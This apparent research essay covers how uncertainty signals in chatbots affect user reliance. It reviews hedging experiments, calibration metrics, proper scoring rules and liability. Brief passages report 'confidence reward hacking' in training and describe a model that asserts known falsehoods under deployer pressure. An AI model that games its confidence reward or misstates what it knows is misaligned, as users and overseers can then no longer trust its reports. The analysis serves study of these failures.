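People rely on an AI system appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. To find out whether an uncertainty signal helps, researchers need to measure how often people accept wrong answers, accept right ones, check the answers, and end up with the right answer.

A fall in the number of wrong answers people accept does not show that a signal helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose users would otherwise act on all 10,000 answers in the worked example, and a warning makes them ignore one in five at random. They avoid 100 of the 500 errors but also ignore 1,900 right answers. A signal that lowers trust in every answer does what a disclaimer is supposed to do, and a developer could get the same result more cheaply by making the chatbot sound less competent.

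Agreement with an AI system is hard to interpret because people might have reached the same answer without help. Bo and colleagues, who ran the experiment in which a disclaimer helped with law school admission questions, therefore counted only the cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer. They also considered responses to good and bad advice together, because someone who ignores all advice avoids being misled but also gets no benefit from the good advice.

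The participants got 36% of the law school questions right alone and 46% after seeing the AI system's advice. If they had always sided with whichever was right, themselves or the AI system, they would have reached 62%, so a perfect signal could have added 16 points.

### "I'm not sure, but"

The usual starting point for research on hedging is an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

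One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The last group saw no AI answers.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
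| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by nine points, and most of the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. The four-point gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the group without any AI system still did best. (A real chatbot that was right 95% of the time would easily beat that group.)

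The figures on checking are more directly relevant to flags. In the group with first-person hedges, people said they had done an internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. With impersonal hedges the figures were 26.9% and 19.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who had no AI answers searched 92.9% of the time. So nearly everyone was able and willing to search, but most people didn't when they had an AI answer, and a hedge led only some of them to do so.

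The experiment also showed no sign that hedging some answers leads people to take the unhedged ones as safe. People who saw no hedges accepted about 67% of the wrong answers. Among wrong answers without a hedge, people in the impersonal-hedge group also accepted about 67%, and people in the first-person group accepted about 56%. The first-person wording may have made people more careful with every answer. But half of the answers had hedges, and hedging only one in ten might well make the rest look safer.

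Willingness to use the system was 3.25 on a five-point scale without hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges. That is a disadvantage for the system's owner, and it fits the argument that competition discourages expressions of doubt. A few participants inferred a legal motive for the hedging. One thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Most of the others took the hedge as a sign that the system had found no good answer or conflicting ones.

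### What readers infer from an answer

When an answer has no hedge, people have to judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how inaccurate these judgments are. They gave 301 people questions with answers and explanations from three language models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also recorded each model's internal confidence, which participants could not see.

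When one answer was right and another was wrong, a model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

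Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy.

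But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. When they rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An uncertainty signal is therefore more useful to the woman with the painkiller, who can ring a pharmacist, than to the tenant who can't afford a lawyer.

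The exact wording strongly affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that, in a simulated trivia task, people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's". Kim and colleagues found far higher reliance than 4% for words similar to the first phrase. One likely reason is that their hedges came before a full, fluent explanation with links, which may have persuaded readers more than the hedge discouraged them. Chatbot answers usually include this kind of explanation too.

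People disagree about what numerical confidence scores mean, even though numbers are more exact than phrases. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about confidence scores. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A sample of eight is too small to show how common each reading is, but a user who reads "85%" as "verified" will check much less than one who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

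### Scores for answers, steps and words

A long answer may be right about one thing and wrong about another, so a single uncertainty score may not show which part is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed uncertainty signals help. Its 192 American participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Participants could also use the model's links and a Google search panel beside each answer.

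A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw one score for the whole answer, displayed as a red bar. Another group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The remaining participants saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

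| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays reliably changed people's accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4%, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. A developer who added shading to make users more careful would have made them less careful. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the model.

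The diagram of reasoning steps also reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links 31.8% of the time and searched the web 24.7% of the time, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Twelve people in the diagram group did not verify answers, and one said the tool had already summarized "all key information".

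Part of this result can be read more favorably, because the diagram may have cut mainly unnecessary searches, as a good signal should. People who saw it searched the web in 33.9% of cases where the model was wrong and 15.7% where it was right, while those who saw no uncertainty information showed no clear difference between the two. The diagram still didn't help people reject more wrong answers. Checking also doesn't guarantee a correct judgment, and one participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions wrong.

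The researchers wanted the displayed uncertainty to resemble what current systems produce, including overconfidence in wrong answers, so they did not select it for quality. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding a score to a chatbot without checking its quality, but it can't show how people would respond to a score that usually identified the errors.

Bo and colleagues also tested highlighted words, but got a different result. They marked words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if below about 61%. On the law school questions, people who saw the highlighting resisted more bad advice but also seemed to follow less good advice, and the overall balance did not clearly improve. When estimating the contents of jars, they became reluctant to adopt even good advice in full. The plain disclaimer did better on the law school questions, and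 participants liked the highlighting less.

Highlighted words increased agreement in one experiment and reduced it in the other. The tasks and displays differed, but both relied on the probability the model gave each word, which readers can easily misunderstand. When "painkiller" and "analgesic" would both fit, the model may give each a modest probability, although the sentence is equally true with either. A user who checks the highlighted words may therefore be checking the model's choice between synonyms rather than a doubtful claim.

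### Signals that do not predict errors

Kim and colleagues added hedges to answers at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. This was a sensible way to measure the effect of the wording, but it meant that people lost nothing by ignoring the hedges.

The effect of a hedge depends on which answers carry it. In their results, a first-person hedge increased the share of wrong answers that people rejected by about 8 percentage points and reduced the share of right answers they accepted by about 4. In the worked example, if the chatbot hedged 1,000 answers at random, 5% of them wrong, users would reject about 4 more wrong answers and accept about 35 fewer right ones. If it hedged the 1,000 flagged answers, 40% of them wrong, users would reject about 34 more wrong answers and accept about 22 fewer right ones. The hedge would probably do more good than harm on the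 flagged answers, but not on the random ones. These estimates are rough and come from an exploratory analysis, but even if they were quite far off, hedging the flagged answers would still work better than hedging at random.

Warren and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment, with 5,151 American AI users, and it has the same limitation. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most versions of both expressed either high or low confidence. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

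On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers labeled high-confidence 3.77 and answers labeled low-confidence 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The label was unrelated to whether the answer was right, but it affected ratings just as much. Both effects were small.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Their trust fell by 1.42 points on average if it was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. Trust fell further if the chatbot had expressed high confidence, but the label made only about a twelfth as much difference as whether the answer was right. So a developer loses some extra trust if users find out about confident errors. The experiment measured only opinions, so it can't show whether anyone would have checked the dose.

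No published experiment on chatbots appears to have varied how well a signal predicts errors while keeping everything else the same. The closest is a 2023 study of a music recommender by Radensky and colleagues. According to Kim and colleagues, it varied the accuracy of the system's stated confidence and found that accurate confidence increased trust the most without encouraging over-reliance. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments on house prices and text classification in which showing uncertainty made people think more carefully or perform better. These results are encouraging, but the stakes in the music study were far lower than a $100,000 loss.

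Real signals are also weaker than the flags in the worked example. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites a study in which one leading method scored a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time on average. The figure for the example's flags would be about 87%, counting ties as half.

### Checking in real conversations

People in experiments know that researchers are watching. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers from real conversations and each user's next message. Users had shared these conversations publicly or agreed to let researchers collect them. A language model sorted the replies to checkable answers by whether the user moved on, asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Users did one of the last two in 28.7% of cases.

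Uncertain wording made little difference. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who moved on was 1.10 times as high after an answer with such wording. If 10 users would normally ask for every 100 who moved on, 11 would ask after uncertain wording. Explicit suggestions to check had a somewhat stronger association, with the ratio 1.23 times as high. These suggestions are closer to a flag, though still far from what the worked example assumes.

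These figures probably understate the effect of a good signal. The records don't show whether anyone left the chat to ring a pharmacist or open another website, so a user who did that and came back satisfied would count as having moved on. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is also a poor check. The study did not compare identical answers with and without a hedge, so chatbots may hedge more on topics that people question anyway.

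Hedges in these conversations were also too common to be very informative. One of the chatbots, Grok, used uncertain wording in 62% of its recorded answers, so a user who checked every hedged answer would have to check most of them.

### Whether users would check three flagged answers in four

None of these studies tested the flag in the worked example, which marks one answer in ten, is right about 40% of the time, and sends the user to a particular person. Still, 75% looks too high. The nearest figure comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people looked up 34% of the hedged answers for themselves. Participants also said they had read the linked sources for about 84% of the hedged answers, but they said much the same about the unhedged ones, and according to the records they opened links only about a third of the time.

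Surveys also show that people check AI answers irregularly. Of the 1,000 AI users Warren and colleagues surveyed, 14 said they always verified answers, 39 said they never did, and the rest said they did some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

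Higher stakes should raise the figure. The participants in these experiments had little or nothing to lose, whereas the woman was about to swallow the pills. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% said an important or high-stakes subject led them to double-check. One of the 192 people Ryser and colleagues questioned trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. But users who see mostly false alarms for months may respond less than people who see eight questions in one sitting.

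The worked example also assumes that users check 10% of answers when they see only a disclaimer, and none of the unflagged answers when the chatbot uses flags. Kim and colleagues' participants looked up about 23% of the unhedged answers, so both figures may be too low. The table shows how the results change under pure comparative fault, assuming that every check exposes the error and the fault shares stay the same.

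| Share of answers that users check | Harm with a disclaimer | Harm with flags | Developer's bill with a disclaimer | Developer's bill with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example: 10% with a disclaimer; 75% of flagged answers, no others | $450,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% with a disclaimer; 34% of flagged answers, no others | $450,000 | $364,000 | $180,000 | $116,400 |
| 23% with a disclaimer; 34% of flagged answers, 23% of others | $385,000 | $341,000 | $154,000 | $95,700 |

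Flags reduce the harm in all three cases, but in the last one they prevent only $44,000 of harm while saving the developer $58,300, so users as a group bear $14,300 more than they would with a disclaimer. This is because most people who receive a flagged error still act on it, and they now bear 90% of the fault instead of 60%.

A jury that learned how most people respond to expressed doubt might blame the user less. But that leniency could make flags cost the developer more than a disclaimer. Suppose jurors put 60% of the fault on the user, whether the user ignored a flag or a disclaimer. With the checking rates in the last row, the developer would then pay $174,900 with flags, $20,900 more than with a disclaimer. At those rates, flags save the developer money only if its share of the fault for an ignored flag stays below about 32%.

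## What an honest signal of reliability requires

The worked example assumes flags that catch 400 of the 500 errors while marking only one answer in ten. Users check only some of the flagged answers, so it matters a great deal how accurately the flags pick out errors. By researchers' measures, some current models achieve part of the accuracy assumed in the example, while others produce confidence scores that carry almost no information.

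### Calibration without resolution

Suppose a chatbot attaches a stated confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, to each answer. A tester then records *a*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To measure calibration, the tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

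ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*q*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ₖ is the number in group *k*, *q*ₖ is the group's average confidence and *a*ₖ is the share that were right.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*q* − *a*)²

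If the chatbot states 95% confidence in all 10,000 answers, each right answer adds 0.05², or 0.0025, and each wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The average is 0.0475. If it states 98.9% for unflagged answers and 60% for flagged ones, the average falls to about 0.0339.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

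- Calibration error is Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*q*ₖ − *a*ₖ)², which resembles the ECE but squares the gaps.
- Resolution is Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*a*ₖ − *ā*)², where *ā* is the share of all answers that were right. It grows as the groups' accuracies move apart.
- Base-rate uncertainty is *ā*(1 − *ā*), which depends only on how often the chatbot is right. In the example it is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475.

The split is exact when all the answers in a group carry the same number.

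| What the chatbot states | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 99% on every answer | 0.040 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0491 |
| 98.9% if unflagged, 60% if flagged | 0 | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.0339 |
| 99% if unflagged, 80% if flagged | 0.021 | 0.0040 | 0.0136 | 0.0379 |

The disclaimer "95% of answers are right" is accurate and, unlike "ChatGPT can make mistakes," gives users the error rate. But its resolution is zero, so it can't help the woman on blood thinners choose which answers to check. The flags improve the Brier score by about 0.0136, all of it from resolution.

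A signal can also be badly calibrated and still more useful than the disclaimer. When the chatbot states 80% for flagged answers that are right only 60% of the time, its ECE is worse than the disclaimer's but its Brier score is better. The developer can fix this signal fairly easily by displaying 60% wherever the model produces 80%. Relabeling can't fix the disclaimer, because the disclaimer puts every answer in the same group.

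Many studies report the AUROC, which is how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, counting ties as half. It is about 87% for the example's flags but 50% for any disclaimer, because a disclaimer gives every answer the same score.

### Asking for a number and comparing repeated answers

Asking the model for a confidence score works with any chatbot and adds almost nothing to the cost. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a request to each multiple-choice question for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 meant complete certainty and 25 a random guess among four options. But the number is itself generated text, and they caution that it may partly reflect the wording of the request.

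Another approach is to ask the same question many times. A model with solid information should keep giving the same answer, while a guess should vary. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, used this procedure:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second model splits the answer into separate claims.
3. The first model answers the same question 20 more times.
4. The second model judges whether each new answer supports a claim (0 points), contradicts it (1 point) or doesn't settle it (half a point).
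5. The confidence in the claim is 1 minus the average number of points.

If 12 of the 20 new answers support the claim that the woman can safely combine the two drugs, 6 contradict it and 2 don't mention it, the confidence is 1 − 7/20, or 65%.

Comparing repeated answers takes far more computation than asking the model for a number, although Liu and colleagues note that ten extra answers are generally enough. It also measures consistency, not truth. If the model learned a false claim from many sources, all 20 answers may repeat it, giving a score of 100%.

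*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with ordinary hedging on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. The researchers used human ratings to train a small model that turns hedges into confidence scores, and they counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. The table gives the AUROC for four of the language models tested.

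| Model | Hedging by default | Hedging when told to | Stated number | Agreement between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 53% | 72% | Not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 81% | 81% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 82% | 49% | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50% | 66% | 71% | 82% |

No method was best for every model. Claude Sonnet 4's stated numbers were no better than chance, but its hedges were quite informative once the researchers told it to hedge when unsure. GPT-5's numbers were much better than its hedges. A developer therefore can't assume that a method from the literature will work on its own model.

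Tao and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the computation that repeated answers require. They measured how well a small model, Qwen3-8B, agreed with itself on 200 SimpleQA questions, then trained it to use hedges that matched. Its AUROC rose from 50% to 73% on a different set of questions, and from 48% to 58% on the remaining SimpleQA questions. The developer generates the repeated answers once, during training, and users get the benefit in a single answer.

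### Training with a proper scoring rule

Developers can also reward a model directly for stating its confidence accurately. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the usual reward, like most benchmarks, gives points only for right answers, which encourages guessing. A proper scoring rule instead gives the model the best expected score when it reports the true probability that its answer is right.

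The Brier score is a proper rule. Suppose the painkiller answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states confidence *q*, its expected penalty is 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*². For any true probability *p*, the same expression simplifies to:

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second part doesn't depend on what the model states. The first part is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so any exaggeration or false modesty makes the expected penalty worse. A rule that looks just as sensible, the plain distance between confidence and outcome, does not have this property:

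| Stated confidence, when the true chance is 60% | Expected penalty with squared distance | Expected penalty with plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a model is scored by the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), its best strategy is to claim complete certainty about any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A developer could choose that scoring rule in good faith and still train its model to exaggerate its confidence.

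*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues at MIT, combines the Brier penalty with the usual point for a right answer. The reward is *a* − (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. A right answer with full confidence earns 1 point, a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing. A model that truthfully reports its probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so its best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state how likely that is.

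The penalty also needs an upper limit, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The logarithmic score is another proper rule, but its penalty can grow without limit. Under that rule, the painkiller answer with an honest 60% confidence would score 0.6 minus a penalty of about 0.67, or −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0, so the model would do better by giving wrong answers on purpose. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer scores 0.36, which is better than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

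Small changes to the reward can remove the incentive to report confidence honestly. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.2*q* because customers like confident answers. The model then maximizes its reward by stating a confidence 10 percentage points above the true probability that its answer is right, which means 70% for the painkiller answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards in which the points for a right answer vary with the stated confidence. It reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets, meaning that a model increased its reward without reporting its confidence more honestly.

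The mathematics establishes which report is best, but training may still fail to produce it. The method also needs questions whose answers a developer can automatically mark right or wrong, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for advice about an eviction notice.

### How informative current scores are

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private questions. Some were spatial puzzles or exact calculations. Others asked for a particular word from a well-known book, or for something the model had no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

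Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, but their confidence contributed different amounts to that score. A model that is right more often has less base-rate uncertainty, so it gets a better score even if its confidence is no more informative. To measure what the confidence added, we can compare each model's score with the one it would have got by stating its own average accuracy on every question.

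| | Right answers | Brier score | Score for stating average accuracy every time | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

By this comparison, Claude's confidence was about twice as informative as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and the human's was more informative than either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done better with an accurate disclaimer. The test probably makes everyone's confidence look more informative than it is, because it mixes calculations that most models get right with questions that nobody can answer. Recognizing an unanswerable question is much easier than noticing a mistake about a drug interaction.

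Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on a harder task, in which they answered 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents three times each. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported between 90% and 100% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. A score that hardly varies works as a disclaimer, and this one also overstated accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

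Claude Fable 5's scores varied more. Of the 97 answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 94.8% were right, compared with 18 of the other 26. Flagging every answer below 90% would have marked about a fifth of the answers and caught 8 of the 13 errors (62%). In the worked example, flags had to catch about 62% of errors before they reduced the developer's bill under pure comparative fault, so Fable 5's scores were roughly at the break-even point. With irrelevant documents mixed in, the same cut-off would have marked nearly a third of the scored answers and caught 14 of 23 errors.

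These are small numbers, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader sometimes marked right answers wrong because of their format. Across all six models tested with the extra documents, 72% of wrong answers came with confidence of 80% or more. Provisionally correcting the grading reduced that to about 50%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but confident errors were common under both gradings.

Results for still newer models mostly concern whether they decline to answer, a crude signal with only two levels. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, scores models on difficult factual questions by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that were wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

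Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. So when Fable 5.1 gave a full answer, it was wrong about one time in four, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon. *Behold Mythos!* reports the same pattern for Fable 5.1's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, which came first for accuracy on an earlier version of the test but 15th for avoiding wrong answers. These error rates don't carry over to everyday use, where questions are easier, but they show that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best at withholding answers it would get wrong.

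### Words that match the score

A good hidden score is no use to the woman if the answer she reads sounds certain anyway. Faithfulness measures this. Liu and colleagues had a model rate how decisively each claim in an answer was worded, from 0 to 1, and compared that with the confidence from repeated answers:

Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

If the chatbot is 65% confident that the two drugs are safe together but states it flatly, the gap for that claim is 0.35. If it also states, correctly and with full confidence, that the painkiller reduces inflammation, the gap for that claim is 0. The whole answer then scores 0.825, so averaging can hide the gap on the one claim that matters.

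A chatbot's confidence figures can be faithful without being calibrated, or calibrated without being faithful. A chatbot that reports 65% because its repeated answers agree 65% of the time is faithful, even if such answers turn out to be right only 40% of the time. A chatbot that displays 95% on everything may be perfectly calibrated overall, but it is unfaithful if its own records show 65% for a particular answer, and this is the failure a claimant's lawyer would most like to find.

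Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 sets of questions, weighting each level of confidence equally. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded fully decisive when their repeated answers disagreed. Telling the models they were highly aware of their own uncertainty, and giving them examples of hedging phrases, raised the average by up to 0.30. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simpler instruction 83% of the time.

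This is encouraging, but the measure has a weakness. A chatbot that always sounded certain would score 0.5, while one that expressed middling confidence in every answer would score 0.75, as high as the best averages in Liu and colleagues' detailed comparison of instructions. A developer could therefore score well on faithfulness by hedging every answer equally, which amounts to a disclaimer and doesn't tell users which answers to check. Testers need to measure resolution as well.

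Improving a model's numerical calibration doesn't automatically make its wording more faithful, either. Liu and colleagues tried three calibration techniques. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one technique and to 0.21 with another. The third, temperature scaling, lowered it only to 0.53 and raised some other models' scores on other questions.

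A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way. If its "perhaps" always meant 80% confidence, for example, a developer could translate the word into that number. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models. They calculated the average confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions, then checked how well it predicted the confidence behind the same phrase on other sets. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its phrases all stood for nearly the same confidence.

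Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. This favors a simple flag over a range of graded phrases.

Models have some trouble putting certainty into words even when they are given the numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities for events such as floods or allergic reactions, and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. On a scale where 1 is best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty. Like the other models, it mostly chose moderate phrases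 such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data. The low score was partly due to how the researchers defined certainty, and another definition raised it to 0.57. Giving the models the summary figures directly didn't help.

It is safer to compute the score first and have ordinary software turn it into words. A prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a fixed list in which "almost certain" means 92%, "likely" 71% and "unlikely" 21%. But the list also has "probable" at 68% and "probably" at 69%, a difference no reader will notice. Tao and colleagues point out that people could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%. For the flagged painkiller answer, "about 4 in 10 answers like this one are wrong" would be harder to misunderstand.

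### What a tester would have to check

A regulator, a court's expert or a hospital choosing a chatbot could test a signal against these requirements:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Calibration | About 60% of the answers marked 60% are right |
| Resolution | Flagged answers are wrong much more often than unflagged ones |
| Faithfulness | The confidence on the screen matches the confidence the system computed |
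| Clear wording | Readers who put a number on the message choose roughly the one the developer meant |
| Validity for the user's question | The signal passes on drug interactions alone, as well as on all questions together |
| Up-to-date testing | The developer repeats the tests whenever the model or its instructions change |
| Outside checks | Someone independent can repeat the tests on questions the developer hasn't seen |

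Validity for the user's question is easy to overlook because averages can hide failures. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 answers are about drug interactions, and only 80% of those are right, compared with about 95.8% of the rest. "95%" is still calibrated for the chatbot as a whole, but it overstates the reliability of the woman's answer by 15 points. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that this is a real danger, since the same phrase from the same model can indicate quite different levels of confidence on different tasks.

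Testing each subject separately takes many questions. In the example, about 1.1% of unflagged answers are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate for unflagged answers about drug interactions is no higher than that, a tester would have to check about 270 of them and find no errors. A developer can do this for medicines, but not for every subject people ask about, so it should probably limit its claims to the subjects it has tested.

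A model update can undo good results. Claude Opus improved from a Brier score of 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.103 in version 4.6, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than Google's older 2.5 models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows are false. Deployers write such instructions, so a pharmacy chain that told its chatbot to sound reassuring could make a signal unreliable even if it had passed all of the developer's tests.

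Outside checks matter because developers choose which figures to publish and how to calculate them. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. The page first listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again about a day later. OpenAI said that results vary between test runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report gave "barely any details" about the test and left out even the number of questions.

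A change of that size could alter whether a careful user should check an answer. If users took the figure as the chance that the answer is wrong, and an error would cost them $1,000, a $20 check would be clearly worth making at 4.2% but would only break even at 2%.

If independent testers publish their questions, developers can train on them, but if they keep the questions secret, nobody else can check the marking for mistakes. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, so publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have spoiled the test so far.

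## Which liability rules would reward honest signals

A developer may lose money by using flags even if they would pass all of these tests. In the worked example, flags prevented $250,000 of harm but saved the developer only $80,000 under pure comparative fault, and under a 50% cut-off they increased what it had to pay. Two economic models of liability for AI errors help show what a better rule would have to do.

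### Who checks and who improves the system

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that may harm a patient. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy, which the doctor cannot see, and sets a price.
2. The doctor decides whether to buy the AI system.
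3. The system recommends one of the treatments. When it hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss.
4. The doctor may pay for a check, which exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.
5. The doctor chooses a treatment, and if it harms the patient, either the doctor or the developer pays.

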